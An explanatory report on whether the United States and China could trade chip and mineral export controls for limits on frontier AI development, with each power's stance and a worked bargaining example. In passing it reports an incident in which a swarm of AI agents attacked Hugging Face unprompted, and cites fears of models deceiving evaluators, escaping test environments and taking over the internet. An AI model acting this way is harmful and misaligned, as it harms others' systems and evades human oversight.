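# Linking limits on AI development to trade and technology controls between the United States and China

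## What does it mean to link AI limits to trade?

Linking AI limits to trade means making a limit on AI development depend on a concession about goods, tariffs or technology. The idea matters mainly between the United States and China. American companies build the most capable AI models and design the best AI chips. Chinese companies are some months behind, and China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Each government can therefore withhold something the other's industry needs, and since 2025 the two have bargained with their restrictions on these goods. That bargaining does not settle whether either could use the same goods to obtain a limit on AI, whether by exchange or by pressure.

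An AI limit is any agreed restraint on developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It might be a cap on computing power, a required test before release, or a pause. The United States and China have no such agreement, but one detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a coalition led by the two countries that would restrict training any model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips and verifying how their owners use them.

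### Chips, minerals and export controls

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of simple calculations over text and images and adjusting the model's internal numbers. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so frontier developers use many thousands of specialised chips, each doing thousands of calculations at once, for weeks or months. A company with fewer or weaker chips must train smaller models or wait longer. Scharre (2024), in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*, pointed out that governments can control access to these chips. Chip factories depend in turn on minerals. Producers of chips, cars and weapons need rare earths and the magnets made from them, as Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* explains, and gallium, germanium and antimony are used in products from semiconductors to satellites and military equipment. China makes 99% of the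 world's primary low-purity gallium, according to a US Geological Survey estimate cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

Both governments restrict these goods through export controls, which forbid sales abroad or require a licence for them. The United States traditionally used such controls to keep "dual-use" goods, civilian products with military uses, away from rivals and to slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. On 7 October 2022 it went much further, restricting sales of high-performance AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China under rules that told officials to refuse licences by default. The Wire China, a news magazine on China's economy, traces the later cycle of retaliation to that decision. China passed its own export control law in 2020 and has since applied it to a growing list of minerals.

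### Four forms of linkage

Linking AI limits to trade is a form of issue linkage, which means making a concession on one subject depend on a concession on another. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) defines the term more narrowly, as the simultaneous negotiation of several issues "for joint settlement".

An example with invented numbers shows why a government would link AI limits to trade. Suppose a cap on AI training would benefit the United States by 3 and harm China by 2, while looser chip controls would benefit China by 4 and harm the United States by 1. Either measure alone would fail because one side would lose from it, but together they would leave each side 2 better off. Tollison and Willett (1979) had this sort of mutual gain in mind in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, but they noted that most well-publicised linkage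 proposals seemed instead to be attempts by countries dominant in one area to extend their power into others.

A side payment is the friendly form of linkage, in which one government gives another something of value on a separate subject to make an agreement worth accepting. *Linkage Diplomacy*, an article on the Anglo-Japanese alliance of 1902–23, uses the term for economic benefits that reinforce security cooperation. For example, Washington could license a chip that it now bans in return for Beijing accepting a cap on the size of training runs. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) sketches a related scheme, led by the United States and its allies, that combines safety regulation with benefit sharing and non-proliferation. It is modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech.

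The United States could also use the same goods as a threat, by cutting off the American chips that China can still buy unless Beijing accepts the cap. In the invented numbers, if losing those chips would leave China 3 points worse off and the cap would leave it 2 points worse off, China would accept the cap but end up worse off than it was before the threat.

Whether a measure is a threat or a side payment depends on the starting point. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the ceiling for licensed sales to China at the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. From that starting point, an offer of anything better would be a side payment, and a move to cut off the H200 would be a threat. Beijing may well choose a different starting point, since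 Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips until 2022 and might regard a relaxation as the return of something they had lost.

Some proposals combine access for members with restrictions on everyone else. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would allow only members, which accept strict AI limits, to buy AI chips and chipmaking equipment. These sales would need approval, which members could expect for chips but not for equipment. The stated reason is that AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a country that joined, built up a chip industry and then left could keep producing chips for a long time.

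In a package, the parties settle several subjects together, without exchanging any one item for another. Putnam (1988) gives the 1978 Bonn economic summit as a clear example. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, the United States committed to freeing domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan made its own pledge. A US-China package would put tariffs, mineral licences, chip licences and an AI limit into one agreement, and all four would take effect or lapse together.

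In the loosest form of linkage, the same officials run talks on separate subjects. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discuss both trade and AI, and CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that they covered the two in one meeting in September 2026. On a strict definition this is not linkage, because neither subject depends on the other, but it makes linkage easy to attempt, since Bessent has a hand in the tariffs, the chip restrictions and the AI dialogue. He leads on US relations with China, and his department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip restrictions that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

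Having the same officials or summits handle both AI and trade is weak evidence of a deal linking them. The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* reports that after President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls. A better test is whether breaking a promise on one subject would affect the promise on the other.

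### Two exchanges that are easy to confuse

When people talk about trading away chip controls, they may mean either of two bargains.

The United States and China already practise one form of linkage, in which each side uses its export controls to bargain over the other's, mainly American controls on chips and Chinese controls on minerals. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in what many observers took as retaliation for American chip restrictions, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). It suspended the ban in November 2025, after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, that put some tariffs and export controls on hold. The truce now runs to 10 January 2027 and the suspension to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research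 institute, told VOA that China had paused the measures aimed at the United States without dismantling its system of controls. Ordinary licensing continues, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that a ban on sales to American military users also remains in place.

The other bargain would exchange an export control for a limit on AI development, and only this one links AI limits to trade in the full sense. Its context is the barter of chips for minerals, which supplies the goods, the negotiators and most of the precedents.

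Trade commitments are easier to verify and reverse than limits on AI development, which matters to a negotiator. A buyer soon knows whether a shipment of magnets has arrived, but outsiders cannot tell whether training runs inside data centres stay below an agreed cap without some system of inspection. A ministry can restore a suspended export control by issuing a notice, but a country that held back its AI development for a year cannot recover the lost time.

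Summits blur the distinction because they can produce agreements on trade and AI at the same time. Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 yielded a longer truce, a Chinese pledge to buy American coal, a plan for lower tariffs on up to $30 billion of goods each way and a new channel for talks on AI, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). The White House named the channel the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides will use it to share testing methods and alert each other to serious AI incidents. Neither task limits AI development. After the leaders met again in November, Bessent described an understanding that a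 human should always take part in major military decisions, which restricts a use of AI but not its development.

Analysts have discussed easing export controls in return for AI limits more than diplomats have, often without enthusiasm. A Council on Foreign Relations essay lists looser AI export controls as one way to get China to accept meaningful limits, which it is now unwilling to do. The essay warns that the United States would then have to hope that China kept its word and did not use its stronger AI against American interests.

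### Why security controls were not for sale

For years American officials would not consider either exchange. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing in August 2023, her hosts asked her to reduce controls on technology with possible military uses. She refused, saying "We don't negotiate on matters of national security" (Fortune, 2023). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, held the same view after he left office, telling The Wire China in 2025 that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation".

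The position follows from the purpose officials gave for the controls. Sullivan argued in October 2024 that companies should not sell advanced technology to countries that could use it to gain a military advantage over the United States, though he rejected a return to the near-total trade barriers of the Cold War, according to Medill on the Hill (2024). If a chip would strengthen a rival's army, a larger soybean order does not offset that harm. A government that offers to lift a control in exchange for trade concessions also invites the suspicion that the danger was never serious. Matt Axelrod, who enforced export controls under Biden, told The Wire China that other countries, especially China, had long accused the United States of using the controls for economic leverage, and that Washington had consistently denied it.

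Officials had another reason not to bargain over the controls, which was their effect on allies. Japan and the Netherlands make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, and they joined the American controls reluctantly and at a cost to their own companies. Just Security observes that such governments will be slower to follow if they think Washington may later bargain the same controls away.

The separation between security controls and trade was never quite as strict as the statements suggested. In 2018, Trump lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE at Xi's personal request. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, told The Wire China that the military rationale for the controls was "a nice lie" and that they were really about economic competition.

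Washington's refusal to bargain over export controls ended in 2025. China answered Trump's April tariffs with export controls on seven rare earths, for which American manufacturers had few other suppliers. Washington then restricted exports of chip-design software, jet engine parts and ethane, a component of natural gas, and offered to lift the new curbs if China resumed rare earth shipments. By June, after talks in London, American export curbs were "explicitly up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Makes Export Controls Negotiable as Part of China Trade Talks* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick openly described the method on CNBC, saying that if China wanted to annoy the United States, the United States could "annoy you back equally" (TTNews, *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*).

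The ethane on that list has little to do with weapons, and China could buy it elsewhere, so Just Security concludes that negotiators restricted it to have something to give back. The article separates such "transactional" controls from "foundational" ones, which serve long-term security, and urges Washington to say which are which. A government loses almost nothing by lifting a control it imposed a month earlier as leverage. The ban on high-end AI chips would matter most in a bargain over AI limits, but it is foundational on almost any reading and was not up for negotiation in London.

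The US has since loosened that ban, but it is unclear what it got in return. In the summer of 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, in return for 15% of the revenue. Some observers saw this as a concession in exchange for rare earths, while Chinese officials said that Washington had acted alone and not at their request. In December Trump approved sales of the H200 for a 25% share. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed the decision, estimated that the H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20. The stated price in both cases was money for the US Treasury, and neither approval was tied to a limit on Chinese AI.

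### Timeline

- **7 October 2022:** The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **December 2024:** China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.
- **April 2025:** China imposes export controls on seven rare earths.
- **June 2025:** At talks in London, the United States agrees to lift recent export controls in return for rare earths.
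- **October 2025:** Trump and Xi agree a trade truce in Busan.
- **8 December 2025:** Trump announces that Nvidia may sell H200 chips to China for a 25% share of revenue.
- **September 2026:** The United States and China announce the Super Intelligence Dialogue.
- **24 November 2026:** China extends the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January 2027.

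## Where do the major powers stand on limiting AI development?

No major power legally limits how fast its companies can develop frontier AI. The United States relies on voluntary commitments from companies. China regulates AI once a company offers it to the public, and the European Union imposes legal duties on developers of large models but doesn't cap what they build. Leaders have said much more than this, and some of President Trump's remarks are hard to reconcile with each other, so it helps to separate each government's binding rules from statements that companies can ignore without penalty.

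### The United States

Trump has refused to slow AI development, mainly because he thinks China would gain from it. He made his fullest statement on 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026). He also called warnings that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX" and claimed the government already had ample criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (MeriTalk, *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*).

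The Trump administration has acted against individual companies but seems less willing to adopt general rules. Anthropic faced a temporary ban on one of its more advanced models, and the Pentagon tried to label its models a security risk. Yet Vice President JD Vance said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" when so many AI companies begged the government to regulate them. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* took him to mean that large firms might want an advantage over their competitors.

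The administration wants to see new models before the public does. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump asked developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The consultancy EY notes that several leading developers had already made similar voluntary agreements in May with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, Fortune (2026) reported. The order gives officials a chance to review a model but not the power to forbid its release.

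On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and to make sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor are to check that the monitoring works. Both report to a committee of the company's board, which must ensure that any problems are fixed. The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and provides for no common auditor or single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and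 police yourselves." The signatories did allow that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

The accord would not slow any company down, even if every company kept its promises, because it sets no level of capability at which training must stop. A company that passed its audits could build its next model as fast as it liked. The United States could hardly offer the accord to China as a concession either, since it gives the government no power to compel the companies.

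Trump's tone softened in November. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Taken literally, that condition would allow a limit that bound China equally, though Trump has never said he would accept one. He came closest on 19 November, when he met Xi in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. He said that both saw at least minimal safeguards as a good thing, but when reporters asked what minimal meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

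On the same day, he told the other APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" and that the United States would not allow anyone to stifle it. Accounts of the speech differ on whether he opposed strong regulation in general or only global regulation. If he objects only to global rules, he could still sign a domestic law, but he would have ruled out an AI limit agreed with China. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports that he said American innovation should not come under foreign control, which suggests he opposed only global regulation.

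Bessent set out a more detailed position in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times reports that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", in addition to the test methods and incident alerts planned for the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and that he warned against illusions about their differences. He also discussed tariff cuts, Chinese purchases of farm goods and a new board on investment, but in the reported remarks he did not make any of them conditional on AI.

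Congress may push harder for limits after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November. They take control in January 2027. Investors worried that tighter rules would follow, and the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% on 5 November, its steepest one-day fall since April 2025, according to Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*. The most drastic proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Sanders describes superintelligent AI as smarter than any human and able to escape human control. He also wants Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause. In September, Senator Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, asked only for a hearing with company executives. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce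 Committee, has said there should be rules for AI but called slowing it an "impossible endeavor", MeriTalk reports.

The new majority can hold hearings and pass bills, but Trump can veto the bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A federal limit on AI will therefore probably need his consent for the next two years. A treaty with China would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

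Binding American rules are narrower. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The federal rules that do the most to slow frontier AI are the chip export controls, which slow it in China rather than in the United States.

### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

The case for slowing down came from inside the American AI industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, without halting training or technical progress. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, because AI systems increasingly help to build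 their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He believed an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

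His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could watch how it trains its models as well as test the finished product. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

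Amodei also wanted Washington to act against China's AI industry by not selling it advanced AI chips, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. He wrote that democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

The two halves of the plan depend on each other. In July, Amodei had argued that China cannot make enough chips of its own to build more powerful models than the United States, but that distillation partly makes up for the shortage by bringing Chinese models within a few months of American ones (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*). If American companies are six months ahead, they can spend at most six months on safety before China catches up, and a wider lead gives them more time. Kumari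 (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts this limit.

So chip controls make slowing down feasible in Amodei's plan, and he does not propose to trade them for Chinese restraint. He confirmed this in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which restated the third step as seeking coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". A negotiator who followed his plan would have to offer Beijing something other than chips.

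Trump agrees that America must stay ahead but has rejected the slowdown, and his chip policy is looser than Amodei's. He has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and by mid-September his administration had not taken tougher steps against smuggling in Southeast Asia or sanctioned Chinese companies caught distilling American models, according to NDTV.

Much of the industry supported pacing, at least in words. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia resisted it, according to an opinion article in The Brussels Times. Huang has a commercial interest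 in resisting, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips if companies slowed down and fewer still if Washington tightened the export controls. Amodei has commercial interests too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

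Even those who want to pace AI development face practical difficulties. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), written with Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, Anton Leicht observed that the industry had not settled what to measure. A pacing rule might limit a model's abilities, the computing power a company uses, or how it divides resources between running current models and developing new ones. If one major developer refused to join, almost as much risk would remain, and the president might be able to use antitrust law to stop the others from coordinating. Singer added that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies had called for tools to make deliberate pacing possible, but that the science of verifying such promises was still young. Leicht and Singer both treat government backing as necessary, and it is missing in the United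 States.

In his November essay, Amodei moves from voluntary steps towards law. He suggests that Congress require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. Congress would also set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would govern the pace of frontier AI generally. Unlike Sanders, he still rejects a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

### China

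China's government has rejected the calls for a slowdown without saying much about what it would accept. A Foreign Ministry spokesman told Reuters on 14 September that talk of threats, and the hostile rivalry that goes with it, could only harm international efforts to govern AI. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst who founded Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that the spokesman was responding to how Americans had framed the proposal, not taking a position on any particular method of pacing. Singer doubts that the refusal is permanent and thinks Beijing may reconsider as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The American government has never offered China a mutual slowdown, so Beijing has not had to decide whether to accept one.

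China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Some services must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. After launch, providers must control content, protect users and label what the AI generates. Regulators can inspect the training data, how workers labelled it, and the algorithms.

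Trump's claim in the *60 Minutes* interview that "China has no guardrails", quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, is therefore wrong about AI products. In some respects a Chinese chatbot faces stricter legal checks before launch than an American one. His claim is closer to the truth about development. The measures do not limit how powerful a model may be, and a company that trained one only for internal use would not be providing a service to the public. Poe Zhao sees a further gap where a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. That may not clearly count as a service either, and the developer has little control over the copies afterwards.

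Chinese officials have described the dangers in terms similar to Amodei's. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, lists recursive self-improvement, models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments. On 1 September the cyberspace regulator also called for vigilance about frontier models escaping such environments. The framework advises developers to check safety during training, but following it is voluntary. It also doesn't give outside evaluators the right to stay inside a company while it trains a model, and that right is central to Amodei's first step. TC260 has since begun work on a guide to developing AI agents securely, which would also be voluntary.

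China presents itself abroad as the advocate of cooperation. In Shenzhen, Xi asked Trump to work more closely with China on preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control, while Beijing continues to object to American chip restrictions, according to Key4biz's *Trump, Xi e Putin a Shenzhen*. In July 2026 China also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. It focuses on open-source models and developing countries, The Brussels Times reports. The organization attracts members by offering access to AI, and its emphasis on open models is hard to reconcile with strict limits, since no government can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

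### Why Chinese commentators read pacing as containment

Chinese commentators saw Amodei's essay as a call for containment, meaning keeping China weaker by denying it technology. The text gave them good reason to, because he called for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls, and said that democracies should keep their lead. To a reader in Beijing, the plan would mean accepting a slowdown on top of the disadvantage China already has. Poe Zhao expects the Chinese government to judge any such proposal by its effect on competition as well as on safety.

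Several commentators argued that Amodei and his opponents in Washington want the same thing. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the state newspaper Global Times that American officials were defending their country's technological dominance while its companies were trying to stop competitors from catching up. He predicted that no company would really slow down, since "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. The article, which the Russian state agency Sputnik republished as *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), cited a figure from Stanford's AI Index showing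 a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models.

Global Times chooses commentators who support the government's line, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese officials or scientists think in private. The accusation of bad faith is also weaker than the point about chips. Amodei could sincerely fear losing control of AI and still want China to stay behind, and his essays strongly suggest that he does both. But his sincerity would not make the package more attractive to Beijing, which would give up speed and get no chips in return. The Brussels Times adds that China is building power stations much faster than the United States, so a slowdown now would limit China just as its advantages become clearer. The next section covers how far these views follow from China's position behind the United States.

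A proposal for an equal pause without new chip restrictions would test China's position more fairly. Sanders has called for something like it, but he does not speak for the American government.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and Russia

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over frontier models. Its AI Act places duties on every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and stricter ones on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that breach their duties under the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw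 a model. The threshold does not cap training, so a company that meets its duties may build a model of any size.

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed pacing on 16 September, and eight EU member states backed a call at the UN General Assembly for control of frontier models. The Brussels Times doubts that this influenced Trump or Xi, since Europe makes few frontier models and had no part in their talks. But the EU's AI Act covers American and Chinese companies that want European customers. If Washington and Beijing agreed on model evaluations, Europe could require them for access to its market.

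The United Kingdom has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release, with the developers' agreement. In 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, but it has not yet done so.

Russia has played a larger part in diplomacy than in AI development. At the APEC business meeting in Shenzhen, President Vladimir Putin offered Asian countries Russian digital platforms and satellite communications, but Key4biz notes that Russia cannot match the industrial capacity of the United States or China in AI. On 19 November, Putin joined Trump and Xi for the first meeting of all three leaders. He said afterwards that they broadly agreed on the need to monitor some uses of AI for security threats, according to iDNES.cz. The talks dealt mainly with Ukraine, nuclear weapons, Iran and international security, and produced no common rules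 on AI.

Even on nuclear weapons, where governments have decades of experience with limits, Trump, Xi and Putin did not commit to reducing their arsenals. They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue, but set no date for it. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

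### Positions in early December 2026

| Power | What it accepts | What it refuses | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary audits and testing before release; sharing test methods and incident alerts with China; "guardrails" that Trump has not defined | Slowing down, or any rule that might let China get ahead | No federal limit on development; chip export controls against China; state laws such as California's SB 53 |
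| China | Cooperation on shared risks; human control of AI; voluntary safety checks during training | The American slowdown proposals; US chip restrictions | Interim Measures, for AI services offered to the public in mainland China |
| European Union | Legal duties for large models; pacing, in von der Leyen's words | Leaving safety to voluntary promises | AI Act, with fines and withdrawal orders but no cap on training |
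| United Kingdom | Testing by agreement with developers | No formal refusal, but no legislation so far | No law on frontier development |
| Russia | Attention to some AI security threats | No stated refusal | No AI commitment from Shenzhen |

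## Why do the leader and the follower want different limits?

The same freeze on AI development would affect the leader and the follower differently. If the United States and China both stopped building stronger models tomorrow, Chinese companies would remain some months behind American ones. The United States would keep its lead but could not extend it, and China could not catch up. The Brussels Times notes that a slowdown that also bound China would freeze the race while the United States still leads. Goldstein and Salib (2026) conclude in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place.

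Suppose the two countries agreed on a ceiling somewhat above today's best American model, perhaps a maximum amount of computing power for any training run. American companies would reach the ceiling first and have to stop, and Chinese companies would get there later, leaving the two countries roughly level. Freezing both countries where they stand would instead preserve the American lead. A country could honestly call either limit equal, but a leader that accepted limits at all would prefer the freeze, and a follower would prefer the common ceiling.

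Chinese strategists also have a historical reason to distrust a freeze that the leader proposes. McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Townhall's opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts an exchange in Beijing in which the columnist mentioned that Washington and Moscow had slowly built nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. A counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is a single remark, but it fits McGuire's account.

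### The leader's fear of cheating

The leader mainly worries that it will comply with a freeze and the follower won't. A follower that kept working in secret could catch up with and then pass a leader that had stopped. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled two countries that agree to pause AI development but continue safety research. The pause benefits both by lowering the risk of catastrophe and saving development costs, but each still has an incentive to advance secretly. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped completely.

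Gan assumes that a mutual pause preserves each country's share of strategic control. This leaves out the follower's main objection, because a country that expects to increase its share by racing loses that expected gain when both stop. The example below includes that loss.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose being ahead in AI is worth 80 to a country, being level is worth 50, and being behind is worth 20. Without limits, there is a 10% risk of a disaster that leaves both countries with 0. With limits, the risk is 2%. If there is no deal and no disaster, the follower has a 30% chance of drawing level. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

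Each country first has to work out what it can expect without an agreement, its outside option:

- **Leader:** 0.9 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50) = 63.9
- **Follower:** 0.9 × (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50) = 26.1

A freeze keeps the leader ahead and the follower behind, with a 98% chance of avoiding disaster:

- **Leader:** 0.98 × 80 = 78.4
- **Follower:** 0.98 × 20 = 19.6

The follower would lose 6.5 from the freeze, so it refuses, even though the freeze would make it much safer. The leader would gain 14.5, so a side payment between 6.5 and 14.5 would leave both better off. If the leader paid 10, for example, it would end up with 68.4 and the follower with 29.6. The follower would value the payment less if the leader could stop paying later.

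The leader gains 14.5, but the two countries together gain only 8. As long as there is no disaster, their positions always add up to 100, so one country can improve its position only at the other's expense. Their combined total rises from 90 to 98 only because the risk of disaster falls. The remaining 6.5 of the leader's gain is what the follower loses.

Whether the follower accepts the freeze depends heavily on its chance of catching up. If that chance falls from 30% to 5%, its outside option falls to 19.35, slightly less than the 19.6 it gets from the freeze, so it accepts without any payment. It would do the same at any chance below about 6%. The leader also gains less from the freeze when the chance is 5%, 7.75 rather than 14.5, because a follower that is unlikely to catch up is less of a threat.

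Fear of disaster can have the same effect. If the follower again has a 30% chance of catching up, but believes that the risk of disaster without limits is 40% rather than 10%, its outside option is worth 0.6 × 29, or 17.4, and it again accepts the freeze without compensation. It would do so at any perceived risk above about 32%, even if it is wrong about the risk or the leader disagrees.

| Case | Leader, no deal | Leader, with limits | Follower, no deal | Follower, with limits |
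|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, starting numbers | 63.9 | 78.4 | 26.1 | 19.6 |
| Freeze, 5% chance of catching up | 70.65 | 78.4 | 19.35 | 19.6 |
| Freeze, follower believes the risk without limits is 40% | 63.9 | 78.4 | 17.4 | 19.6 |
| Common ceiling, starting numbers | 63.9 | 49 | 26.1 | 49 |

The last row shows a common ceiling at which both countries end up level. Each gets 0.98 × 50, or 49. The follower would gladly accept this limit, but the leader would refuse it. Both would accept some limits between the freeze and the ceiling without any payment. With these numbers, any limit that leaves the follower with between a 22% and a 49% chance of drawing level makes both better off than no deal. The leader would in effect be giving up part of its lead in exchange for the follower's agreement.

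With the same numbers, the leader worries more about cheating because it has more to lose. Suppose the follower cheats, gets ahead and brings the risk back up to 10%. The leader is left with 0.9 × 20, or 18, instead of 78.4. If the leader cheats, the follower also gets 18, but instead of only 19.6. The leader would prefer no deal if it put the chance of being cheated in this way above 24%. If the deal also included a side payment of 10 that the leader could not recover, that threshold would fall to about 7%. Paying the follower to join therefore makes good inspection more important to the leader.

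### What the example leaves out

The biggest omission is the value of AI progress. A freeze would also deprive both countries of the medicines, economic growth and military uses that stronger models might bring. If the leader valued these at more than 14.5, it would reject the freeze even with perfect compliance. The follower would lose these benefits on top of the 6.5, so the leader would have to offer it more.

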